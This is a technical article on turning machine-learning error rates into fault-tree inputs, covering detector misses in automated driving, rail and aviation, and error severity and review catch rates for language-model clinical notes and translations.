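P = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k)

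Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The team calculated P separately for normal and crowded scenes, defining a crowded scene as one with more than ten objects within 40 m. For p, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval instead of the measured miss rate.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
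| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one crash in 10,000 approaches.

To account for exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection and that intersections are 500 m apart. They divide driving into "states", each lasting a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.11 m. About one state in 450 therefore ends an approach, and the bound becomes 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

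An hour of driving contains 36,000 states, so a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per state is equivalent to 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in about 126 hours. An analyst who entered 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in a fault tree as an hourly rate would understate the bound by a factor of 36,000.

### Three misses in 67 frames

Crowded scenes supply 89% of the bound because the sample is small, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in normal scenes. A miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means about three misses. The 99% interval adds 6.5 percentage points to that measured rate, compared with only 1.5 points for the 1,479 normal frames.

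The upper limit for crowded scenes is 1.6 times the limit for normal ones, but the formula gives a probability of 14 misses that is about 180 times as high. If the measured rates were used instead of the upper limits, the total would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, and crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of it.

Testing more crowded frames would lower the bound more than retraining the detector would. If the team tested 1,479 crowded frames and the miss rate stayed at 4.5%, the bound would fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a ninth of its current value. An engineer who read only the final figures might instead conclude that the detector struggles in crowds and retrain it.

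The present value is also too low for its stated confidence level. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for samples of more than 30 frames, but it works poorly with only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which raises the bound to about 1.6 × 10⁻³ per approach, 16 times the published figure.

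### The same car missed every time

All these figures assume that each miss is independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which a detector will probably keep missing if it misses them once. They also suggest that position errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by a reflective car body will recur in every frame because the body doesn't change.

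In the extreme case, the detector always misses the same 5.2% of cars and always finds the rest. The miss rate per frame is still 5.2%, but 5.2% of approaches end in a crash. That is about 500 times the bound, and at 80 approaches an hour there would be four crashes an hour.

Real detectors presumably fall in between, and a small amount of dependence is enough to invalidate the result. Suppose the detector always misses one car in 1,000, perhaps a low trailer or a car with an odd load. These cars add about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, too little to notice within a margin of 1.5 points. But they add 10⁻³ to the probability of a crash per approach, which is ten times the bound.

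To reveal this problem, the team would need to test more cars, not more frames of the same cars, and count misses per approach. To show with 95% confidence that the detector persistently misses fewer than one car in 10,000, the team would need to test about 30,000 different stopped cars with no persistent misses.

The tracker does not help here either, because it can only keep an object that the detector has found at least once. But it is very effective against independent misses. Even at the upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0%, nine misses in a row would occur in only about five approaches in a billion. If misses were independent, counting any 14 of them as a crash would overstate the risk by a factor of nearly 20,000.

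The published bound can therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on an assumption that the test did not check. Persistent misses probably account for most of the real risk, so they should have their own branch in the fault tree, with a probability per car instead of per frame. Salay and colleagues propose a similar split for future work, with one formula for typical cars and another for atypical ones.

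### A fault tree made of error patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima turn the stopped-car reasoning into a general method. Their STEAM model describes hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as "at least 14 misses in 55 frames". MoSAFE, the accompanying analysis method, traces dangerous vehicle behaviour back through the software to the error patterns that can cause it.

The first stage needs only a simple model of the car and the road. In the example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle, brakes gently at 1 m/s² and can brake at up to 8 m/s² in an emergency. The analyst interrupts the braking for different lengths of time and calculates the impact speed for each, then uses injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants to assign the severity class.

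| Total interruption of braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

A two-second interruption may cause no injury and a four-second one may be fatal, so a fault tree with separate top events for different severities needs a separate error pattern for each. In the scenario, which has 150 time steps at ten frames a second, a collision becomes possible when braking stops for 19 steps, and a collision of severity S3 becomes possible when it stops for 36.

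The table gives the worst case for each total duration, which is a single interruption. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds add up to four seconds but lead to an impact at only 6 m/s, the same as a single interruption of 2.39 seconds. The pair counts as a possible S3 if classified by total duration, but it is an S1 by actual impact speed.

In the second stage, the analyst works back through the planner and the tracker. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker reports no car, so their failures follow the same pattern. The detector's pattern is harder to state exactly because the tracker hides some of the detector's misses. But the tracker never adds any, so the detector must have missed the car in at least as many frames as the tracker did. "At least k misses by the detector" therefore covers every dangerous case and some harmless ones. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mark this step in their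 fault tree with a different arrow to show that the lower event may, but need not, cause the upper one.

They checked the result by running their own driving software in a detailed simulator and suppressing detections of the stopped car for varying numbers of consecutive frames. The analysis had predicted that seven missed frames would be safe, or 16 if the detector had already found the car once and the tracker could bridge nine. In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused them in every run. The prediction was lower mainly because it assumed that the automated car would accelerate as hard as possible during the missed frames, and the software accelerated less.

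The simulation supports the claim that the analysis is conservative, at least in this scenario, and its 500 runs took only 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. But 100 runs without a collision show only that the collision probability with 23 missed frames is below about 3%, at 95% confidence, so the limit of 24 is less certain than it looks.

The value of the more accurate limit depends entirely on whether misses are independent. This table applies both limits to the miss rates from the KITTI test, using the upper limits of 6.7% and 11.0% for the independent case:

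| Misses that count as a crash | Crashes if misses are independent | Crashes if the same 5.2% of cars are always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 55 frames | 1 in 10,000 approaches | 1 in 19 approaches |
| 24 of 56 frames | About 1 in 20 billion approaches | 1 in 19 approaches |

If misses are independent from frame to frame, tolerating ten more missed frames lowers the bound by a factor of about two million, but it makes no difference for a car that the detector misses in every frame.

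### One wrong input or two

A planner also needs the car's own speed, and it brakes too weakly if the speed estimate is too low. The fault tree by Czarnecki and Kuwajima covers both inputs. Put into words, it looks like this:

- Hazardous braking on the approach to a stopped car (OR gate)
  - Single-input failure (AND gate)
    - The tracker loses the car for too long
    - The speed estimate is within tolerance
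  - Single-input failure (AND gate)
    - The tracker loses the car only briefly, if at all
    - The speed estimate is too low
  - Multi-input failure (AND gate)
    - The tracker loses the car for too long
    - The speed estimate is too low

Small speed errors do little harm in the example. The required braking grows with the square of the car's speed, so underestimating the speed by 7% weakens the braking by 14%. But the planner keeps recalculating and brakes harder as the gap closes, so the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm. Even with half the required braking, the car overshoots by less than 2 m, which is within the planned gap of 5 m.

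A speed error and a run of misses that are each tolerable alone can together cause a crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore calculate the critical number of misses under the worst tolerable speed error. An analyst who set the two limits separately would leave some crashes out of the fault tree.

If both failures are rare, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the probability of losing track of the car plus the probability of a bad speed estimate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima drop the multi-input branch because the two kinds of error are independent in their system. As at any OR gate, the sum would not underestimate the probability even if the errors were dependent.

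The method also needs software with interfaces that people can read, such as a list of tracked objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that it does not work for systems made mostly of neural networks, because the signals between the parts have no fixed meaning that an analyst could set a limit on.

### Redundant sensors and common causes

The usual way to make a miss less likely is to add a second sensor or detector, so that a miss requires both to fail. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this to driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. Each detection module has two camera channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does.

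They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them. They also assume that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its camera images, twice every 24 hours:

2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ missed obstacles per hour

The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, about half the value its own inputs give. Either figure is far above the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design uses three modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree:

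2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour

This is nearly 300 times better than the target, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could make such trains acceptably safe. They also find that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result. The conclusion therefore depends on a product of six miss rates, one for each channel in the train.

A common cause is a single condition that makes several components fail at once, and it can invalidate this kind of calculation. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where one channel misses an obstacle, the other five miss it too. The train then misses an obstacle at a rate of 2/24 × 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times the tolerable rate. To keep the rate tolerable, the other five channels would have to miss the obstacle in fewer than about one in 33,000 of those cases.

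Gleirscher and colleagues rule out many common causes by design. The two channels in a module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. Weather remains a common cause because fog, snow or a sandstorm affects every camera on the train. They argue that at least one channel will detect that its images show only white noise or no shapes, and will trigger an emergency stop. This argument doesn't cover light fog or dusk, which could hide a dark obstacle while the rest of the scene stays visible.

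The obstacle itself can also be a common cause. A fallen branch the same colour as the track bed may be hard for any camera-based method to detect. To check for this, Gleirscher and colleagues propose recording which pixels were essential to each channel's decision and running a chi-squared test for a statistical link between the two sets of pixels. If the test shows a link, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

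This test is rather indirect. Two channels could rely on unrelated pixels and still both miss the branch, and finding no link doesn't prove there is none. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more direct. In 10,000 images of different obstacles, independent channels with a 4% miss rate should share about 16 misses, so a count of 100 would be clear evidence of dependence. Checking all six channels this way is much harder, because supporting the hourly target at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a single shared miss.

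According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. Duplicating a part that wears out helps because the copies tend to break at different times. Duplicating a neural network doesn't help when it misreads an image, because the copy will misread it in the same way. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore suggest certifying the train under UL 4600, which allows for errors caused by imperfect training of the network.

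A second network can also act as a monitor. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) pairs an object detector with a network that recognises inputs unlike its training data. Either network can trigger the brakes, so the system misses a hazard only if both fail. The fault tree includes the networks' shared processor as a common cause of failure, because a slow monitor can make the detector miss its deadline.

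For recognition errors, however, Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the two networks are independent because they were trained separately. They also assume independence from one moment to the next, which they admit is "not strictly true in practice". Multiplying the two failure probabilities could therefore overstate or understate the risk. An unusual-looking vehicle may cause a detector error but also trigger the monitor, so the product would be too high. The product would be too low if the detector misses pedestrians in ordinary streets, where the monitor may raise no alarm. The correct input to the AND gate is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm given that the detector has missed something, which a team can measure by running the monitor on the detector's misses.

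### From a failure budget to a miss rate

The calculations so far start from a detector's test results and work up to the harm. Aviation engineers usually start from a limit on the harm, divide it among the parts of the system and derive a requirement for each part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

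Aviation safety assessments do not normally give software a failure probability, and a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. Pai argues that a probability still makes sense because the images vary. If difficult images appear with a certain frequency, the network fails with that frequency. The probability then depends on both the network and its environment, so a different airport could change it.

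The derivation goes as follows:

1. A missing or false warning is a "minor" failure, because the pilots are also watching for signs. The limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. An earlier fault tree for the system allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
3. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more.
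4. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image uses up the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

At a 10% miss rate, the probability of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A system can therefore miss only one sign in 20,000 even if its network misses one image in ten. The result depends strongly on the rule for confirming a sign. An earlier assessment of the same system allowed a miss rate of 19% and required only five detections. In Pai's model, a system with those values fails about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, twice the budget.

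Pai also calculates that it would take 26,393 independent test images to show that the network meets its requirement, with a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points and a 0.1% chance of a misleading result.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, provided that engineers verify it with realistic, dependent data. He also claims that the requirement meets the safety budget "by construction", but this is true only if misses are independent. A network that always misses the same 10% of signs, perhaps the faded ones, satisfies the limit of 10% per image but fails on 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the budget.

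The second step's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on missed signs per taxi operation is the safer requirement because it stays valid however the misses cluster. Testing it directly at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure. That is fewer than 26,393, but each approach needs its own sequence of images, and the signs and conditions must be as varied as those in service.

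Pai's model leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and he notes that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### A checklist for a basic event

An error rate can be used in a fault tree only with a description of what it measures. A description with six entries covers the mistakes in this section's examples, and the right-hand column of the table gives those entries for the stopped car.

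| Entry | What to record | Stopped-car example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A probability per frame, object or approach, or a rate per hour | Probability per approach, with 80 approaches an hour |
| Situation | Where the error can do harm, and how often the vehicle is there | A stopped car at every intersection, speeds up to 40 km/h, clear daylight |
| Error pattern | How many errors it takes, over what time and in what order | At least 14 missed frames out of 55, in any order |
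| Dependence | Which errors share a cause, and the evidence for treating the rest as independent | Independence assumed without a test; unusual cars need their own branch |
| Confidence bound | The sample size, the confidence level and the method | 99% limits from 1,479 normal and 67 crowded frames, by normal approximation |
| Software version | The detector, the tracker and the planner's settings | PointPillars, a tracker that drops objects after nine misses, braking up to 2.86 m/s² |

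The unit has to fit the situation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend a frequency per hour or kilometre for situations that happen as events, such as approaching a stop sign, and a share of driving time or distance for situations that can last indefinitely, such as following another vehicle.

A new tracker, like a new planner, changes the risk even if the detector stays the same. Suppose an update makes the tracker drop objects after five missed frames instead of nine, so phantom objects disappear sooner. The critical number of misses for the stopped car falls from 14 to 10, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 6 × 10⁻³ per approach.

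## Weighting language model errors when the use is known

Like a perception error, a wrong dose in a clinical note can cause harm only if someone acts on it. If an analyst knows who will read the text and what decision depends on it, they can use most of the method from automated driving.

| Automated driving | Text from a language model | Example in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation and its exposure | The kind of case, and how often it comes up | A patient with a drug allergy needs a prescription |
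| Detector | The model that writes the text | Software that turns a recorded consultation into a note |
| Tracker | Review that catches mistakes before anyone acts | The doctor reads and signs the note |
| Planner | The person or program that acts on the text | Another doctor, prescribing software or a billing clerk |
| Collision | The harm | An allergic reaction |

Written out for text, with review as a separate factor, the harm-rate identity becomes:

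harm rate = sum over kinds of case of (frequency of the case) × (probability of a serious error) × (probability that review misses it) × (probability of harm if it gets through)

A serious error here is one that would change the decision if nobody corrected it. The formula applies only when the reader wants the text to be right, so it does not cover deliberate misuse.

When a program acts on a language model's text, a team can run the program on both the correct text and the model's text and compare the outputs, as with a planner in automated driving. For example, prescribing software that reads only drug names and doses will produce the same order even if the note gets the family history wrong. Clinicians are harder to test because a doctor who has read one version of a note cannot read the other fresh, and two doctors may decide differently after reading the same text. Several research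 teams have instead asked experts how much each error would matter.

### Word errors and clinical meaning

Speech recognition has a raw error rate much like a detector's miss rate. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%, but the meaning is reversed. The transcript "there's some extra bleeding" would score 40%, because one word is wrong and another is missing, even though it means the same as the original.

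The team took 298 patient utterances from 42 consultations. Half of the consultations were calls between an automated agent and real patients after cataract surgery, and the rest were mock primary care appointments. Two clinicians compared the correct transcript of each utterance with the software's version. They judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant.

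Word error rate predicted these ratings poorly. Transcripts with significant errors scored only slightly worse on average than harmless ones. Metrics that use neural networks to compare meanings did somewhat better, but Ellis and colleagues consider none of them reliable.

Their choice of utterances probably made the link look weaker than it is. They left out perfect transcripts, which cannot have clinical impact, and deliberately included mock-appointment utterances with word error rates of 40% or more. Because of this selection, the sample also cannot show how often significant errors occur in practice.

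The clinicians gave the same rating to 79% of the utterances. Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact, so the choice of rater should affect a count of significant errors less than a count of errors with any impact.

Ellis and colleagues then tuned a prompt for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce the ratings, heavily penalizing it for calling a significant error harmless. On 50 utterances not used in the tuning, the model matched the clinicians' final agreed ratings 90% of the time. Such a judge could sort thousands of errors cheaply, but its ratings are no better evidence of harm than those of the two clinicians it was tuned to match.

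### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

A model that summarises a consultation can write something nobody said (a hallucination, roughly a false positive) or leave out something relevant (an omission, roughly a false negative). Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both in 450 clinical notes, most of which GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments, run mainly to compare prompts, with 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

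| All 18 experiments together | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 1,000 notes | 187 | 636 |

Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note. The percentages make them look only a little over twice as common because the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, which are far more numerous than the note sentences used for the hallucination rate.

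Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. By their ratings, this is true of an individual error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A fault tree for patient harm needs the rate of major errors per note, and a team that worked only on hallucinations would leave most of those errors in place.

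The totals do not describe any one product either. A single experiment, in which the model listed the facts before writing the note, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. One of the two best prompts led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used the original prompts, call these results better than the error rates reported for human notes. In their comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues tested each new prompt on the same consultations as the baseline it was meant to improve on, so the best prompts may do worse on new consultations.

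The team then graded the risk of the major errors by combining likelihood with consequence, as makers of medical devices do. The consequences range from inconvenience for one patient to the death of several. The likelihood is the share of notes with the error, sorted into bands, with "very low" for anything under 1%. A test of 25 notes cannot support that label, because even if it finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The likelihood also covers only how often the error occurs, so the grade doesn't include how often the error would lead to the consequence.

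According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies on medical summarisation found only one that analysed the risks to patients. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so an analyst cannot take a typical rate from these studies to use in a fault tree.

### Medical advice and missing recommendations

Omissions matter even more when a doctor asks a model what to do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 written questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed a total of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 1 to 3, and an error of omission if it leaves out one rated 7 to 9. An error counts as severe only if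 all three raters considered it severe.

Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing for the patient would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

The probability that an omission causes harm depends heavily on the doctor. If a model leaves out a blood test, the patient still gets it when the doctor would have ordered it anyway, but not when the doctor assumes the model's list is complete. Wu and colleagues count both cases as the same error, and their automatic grader often marks an action as missing when the answer only implied it. They suggest that the fault may lie with the clinician who blindly follows an incomplete plan.

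The benchmark also includes ten variations of each case, with changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 test items. Versions of the same case are not independent, just as consecutive camera frames of the same car are not. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results for versions of the same case. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole cases. An analyst who treated the items as independent would get intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

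### How researchers choose severity weights

Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24 in their overall score. They tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models, so the weights are not a claim that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. They state that the scores and harm rates are not rates of real clinical events.

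Translation researchers have used severity weights for longer. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from two EU projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, annotators mark each error and label its type and severity. The recommended weights are 1 for a minor error and 10 for a major one, and *Human Evaluation of English--Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) uses them unchanged.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google adapted the scheme in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of translation systems and the ability to tell them apart. They weighted minor punctuation errors at 0.1 and passages too garbled to analyse at 25.

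Other users weight errors differently. The translation company Unbabel gives minor, major and critical errors weights of 1, 5 and 10, according to *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so the worst error counts only four times as much as the mildest.

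The weight given to major errors can decide which translation ranks higher. Suppose one translation has eight minor errors, each with a weight of 1, and another has a single major error. If major errors have a weight of 5, the penalty scores are 8 and 5, and the translation with the major error ranks higher. If they have a weight of 10, the scores are 8 and 10, and it ranks lower. Neither set of scores measures what would happen to someone who relied on the translations.

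In Freitag and colleagues' data, the choice of annotators affected the rankings more than the error weights did. One human translation from English to German ranked last of ten in the original evaluation but third under MQM. Professional translators who simply rated each passage from 0 to 6 ranked the ten translations in the same order as MQM, except for one swapped pair. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked that human translation fifth.

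Freitag and colleagues also dropped the "critical" class that many versions of MQM include, because what counts as critical often depends on context. This is reasonable for general translation, since a wrong number that is trivial in a travel blog may be fatal in a drug leaflet. In a fault tree for the leaflet, the critical errors are the ones that matter, and the analyst can define them because the use is known.

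Using a language model as the grader does not remove the problem. Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, but its main task was to match recommendations to a list that experts had already rated. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an earlier result in which language models gave absolute scores and their agreement was close to chance (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Each model was consistent with itself, so a single judge might still rank systems usefully, but a basic event requires an absolute value, which would depend on the choice of judge.

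### Review as a barrier

A tracker keeps isolated misses from reaching the planner, and a reviewer can likewise keep errors in a text from reaching the people who use it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of review on 217 notes that doctors at two US health care organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

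| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (64%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (15%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors but only 91% of the clinically significant ones. These are net figures, because reviewers can also introduce errors. If they had removed significant errors at the same rate as the rest, about 26 would have remained instead of 41. A team measuring how well review works should therefore count serious errors separately.

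*For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from recorded consultations, cites the fall from 64% to 8% as evidence that human review makes a difference. Most of that fall came from the transcriptionists, and a clinic that uses such software may not have any. The doctors removed about half of the significant errors that reached them. The transcriptionists had already missed those errors, so doctors might catch a larger share of the errors in unedited notes, but an analyst should not assume that they would catch 95%.

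*For the record* points out that omissions may be hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. If so, a single catch rate for all errors would be too high for omissions, which made up most of the major errors in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. The fault tree should have separate branches for omissions and other errors, each with its own catch rate.

An analyst also has to check whether the severity ratings already account for review. Ellis and colleagues asked the clinicians to assume that the error stayed uncorrected, as did Asgari and colleagues. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 31 physicians, asked how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. Such ratings can be combined with the rate at which reviewers catch errors. If the raters had instead judged the likely harm in a clinic where doctors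 check every note, multiplying by the share of errors that get past review would discount the same errors twice, as the motorway model did with dangerous situations.

Sometimes it is better to remove the model from a branch of the fault tree. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system at several Taiwanese hospitals in which a model occasionally invented a patient's average temperature. The developers tightened the prompts and required a nurse to confirm every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now copies vital signs directly from the record, and the model only summarises written reports.

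A second model can also act as reviewer, although it may miss the same errors as the first. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a model did better when reviewing another model's advice than its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. They suggest that errors by different models are partly uncorrelated. The gain is too small to justify multiplying the two models' error rates as if they were independent. The final reviewer's quality mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work.

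### When fewer errors lead to weaker review

Review rates and error rates may also depend on each other. To see the effect of severity, suppose a clinic is choosing between two models that write notes. Model A makes 20 errors per 1,000 notes, 10% of them serious, and Model B makes 10, 40% of them serious. Model B therefore makes half as many errors as Model A but twice as many serious ones, 4 per 1,000 notes rather than 2.

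| Invented figures, per 1,000 notes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 20 | 10 |
| Serious errors | 2 | 4 |
| Serious errors left if reviewers catch 80% for both models | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Serious errors left if they catch 80% for A and 50% for B | 0.4 | 2 |

Model B has half the raw error rate of model A but makes twice as many serious errors. If reviewers check both models' notes equally carefully, twice as many serious errors remain in model B's notes. If they relax because model B rarely makes errors, five times as many remain. The clinic's reviewers would need to catch 90% of model B's serious errors for it to match model A.

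Both invented models make far fewer serious errors than the GPT-4 system that Asgari and colleagues tested. With its two best prompts, that system made 11 and 2 major errors in 25 notes, or 440 and 80 per 1,000 notes. Newer models may do better, but reviewers would then see errors less often, and it would be more of a concern that they might check less carefully.

The evidence that doctors overlook errors in drafts is fairly strong, at least in simulations. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%, well below that of even the relaxed reviewers in the example.

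The simulation does not show that rarer errors make review worse, because the researchers did not vary the number of errors and compare the catch rates. Wu and colleagues argue that, in general, people are more likely to accept a system's mistakes without noticing when the system is more accurate, an effect known as automation bias. This is plausible, but the drop from 80% to 50% in the example is not based on a measurement.

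Measuring the catch rate under realistic conditions is difficult. Model B makes one serious error in 250 notes, so a team would need about 25,000 notes to observe 100 of them. Planting errors is quicker, and four in 18 drafts is enough for a small simulation. But a doctor who finds mistakes in a fifth of the drafts may become more alert than one who has seen none for weeks, so the test could overstate the catch rate in normal use. A clinic could compromise by planting a few errors over several months and removing any missed ones before anyone acts on the note.

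### From severity ratings to harm

All these studies count errors, and Zhou and colleagues also count how many survive review. They all rely on judgement to decide which errors are serious. Zhou and colleagues call an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, and they include indirect effects such as billing mistakes and lawsuits. A top event such as "patient injured by wrong treatment" needs a narrower definition of a serious error, so using the 21 errors that remained after review would overstate the input.

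These studies, like most of the driving models, omit the last factor in the identity, the probability of harm if a serious error gets through. One way to estimate it would be to follow errors in signed notes and see whether they caused harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such errors cause harm, a team would have to follow about 300 of them without finding a case of harm. Zhou and colleagues found 21 significant errors in 217 signed notes. At that error rate, the team would need about 3,100 signed notes, plus access to the patients' later records. The team would also have to correct any dangerous error it found, which would prevent some of the harm it was trying to count.

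Changed decisions are easier to observe than injuries. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. The plans scored higher when AI was available, but the physicians still scored below many models alone because they often left out good recommendations from the assistant.

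A model's error rate is a poor guide to the plan the patient receives, because a doctor can filter out the model's mistakes and can also discard its correct advice, much as a driving planner might ignore a real object. If the fault tree's top event is harm from the whole consultation, the team needs the error rate of the final plans. If it is the extra harm from introducing the model, the team needs the difference between plans written with and without it. The randomised design gives that difference directly, although the score measures agreement with expert ratings on written cases and does not include patient outcomes.

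A similar design could come closer to the planner metrics. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to receive either a correct note or the same note with one error, then compare the treatments they order. Suppose 5% of doctors with the correct note order an unsafe drug, and 35% of those with the faulty note do. The error then adds 30 percentage points to the probability of an unsafe order. With 100 doctors in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 20 to 40 points. Researchers would still have to estimate how often an unsafe order injures a patient, for example from records of adverse drug reactions.

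Any such number holds only for the workflow that produced it. Suppose a note leaves out a penicillin allergy. If the prescribing software checks a separate allergy list, the pharmacist sees a warning and the omission may do no harm. If the hospital later has the software take allergies from the note, the same omission can lead directly to the wrong prescription. The model's error rate has not changed, but the analyst has to recalculate the weight, just as they would if a car's planner changed.

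## Refusal rates when the use is unknown

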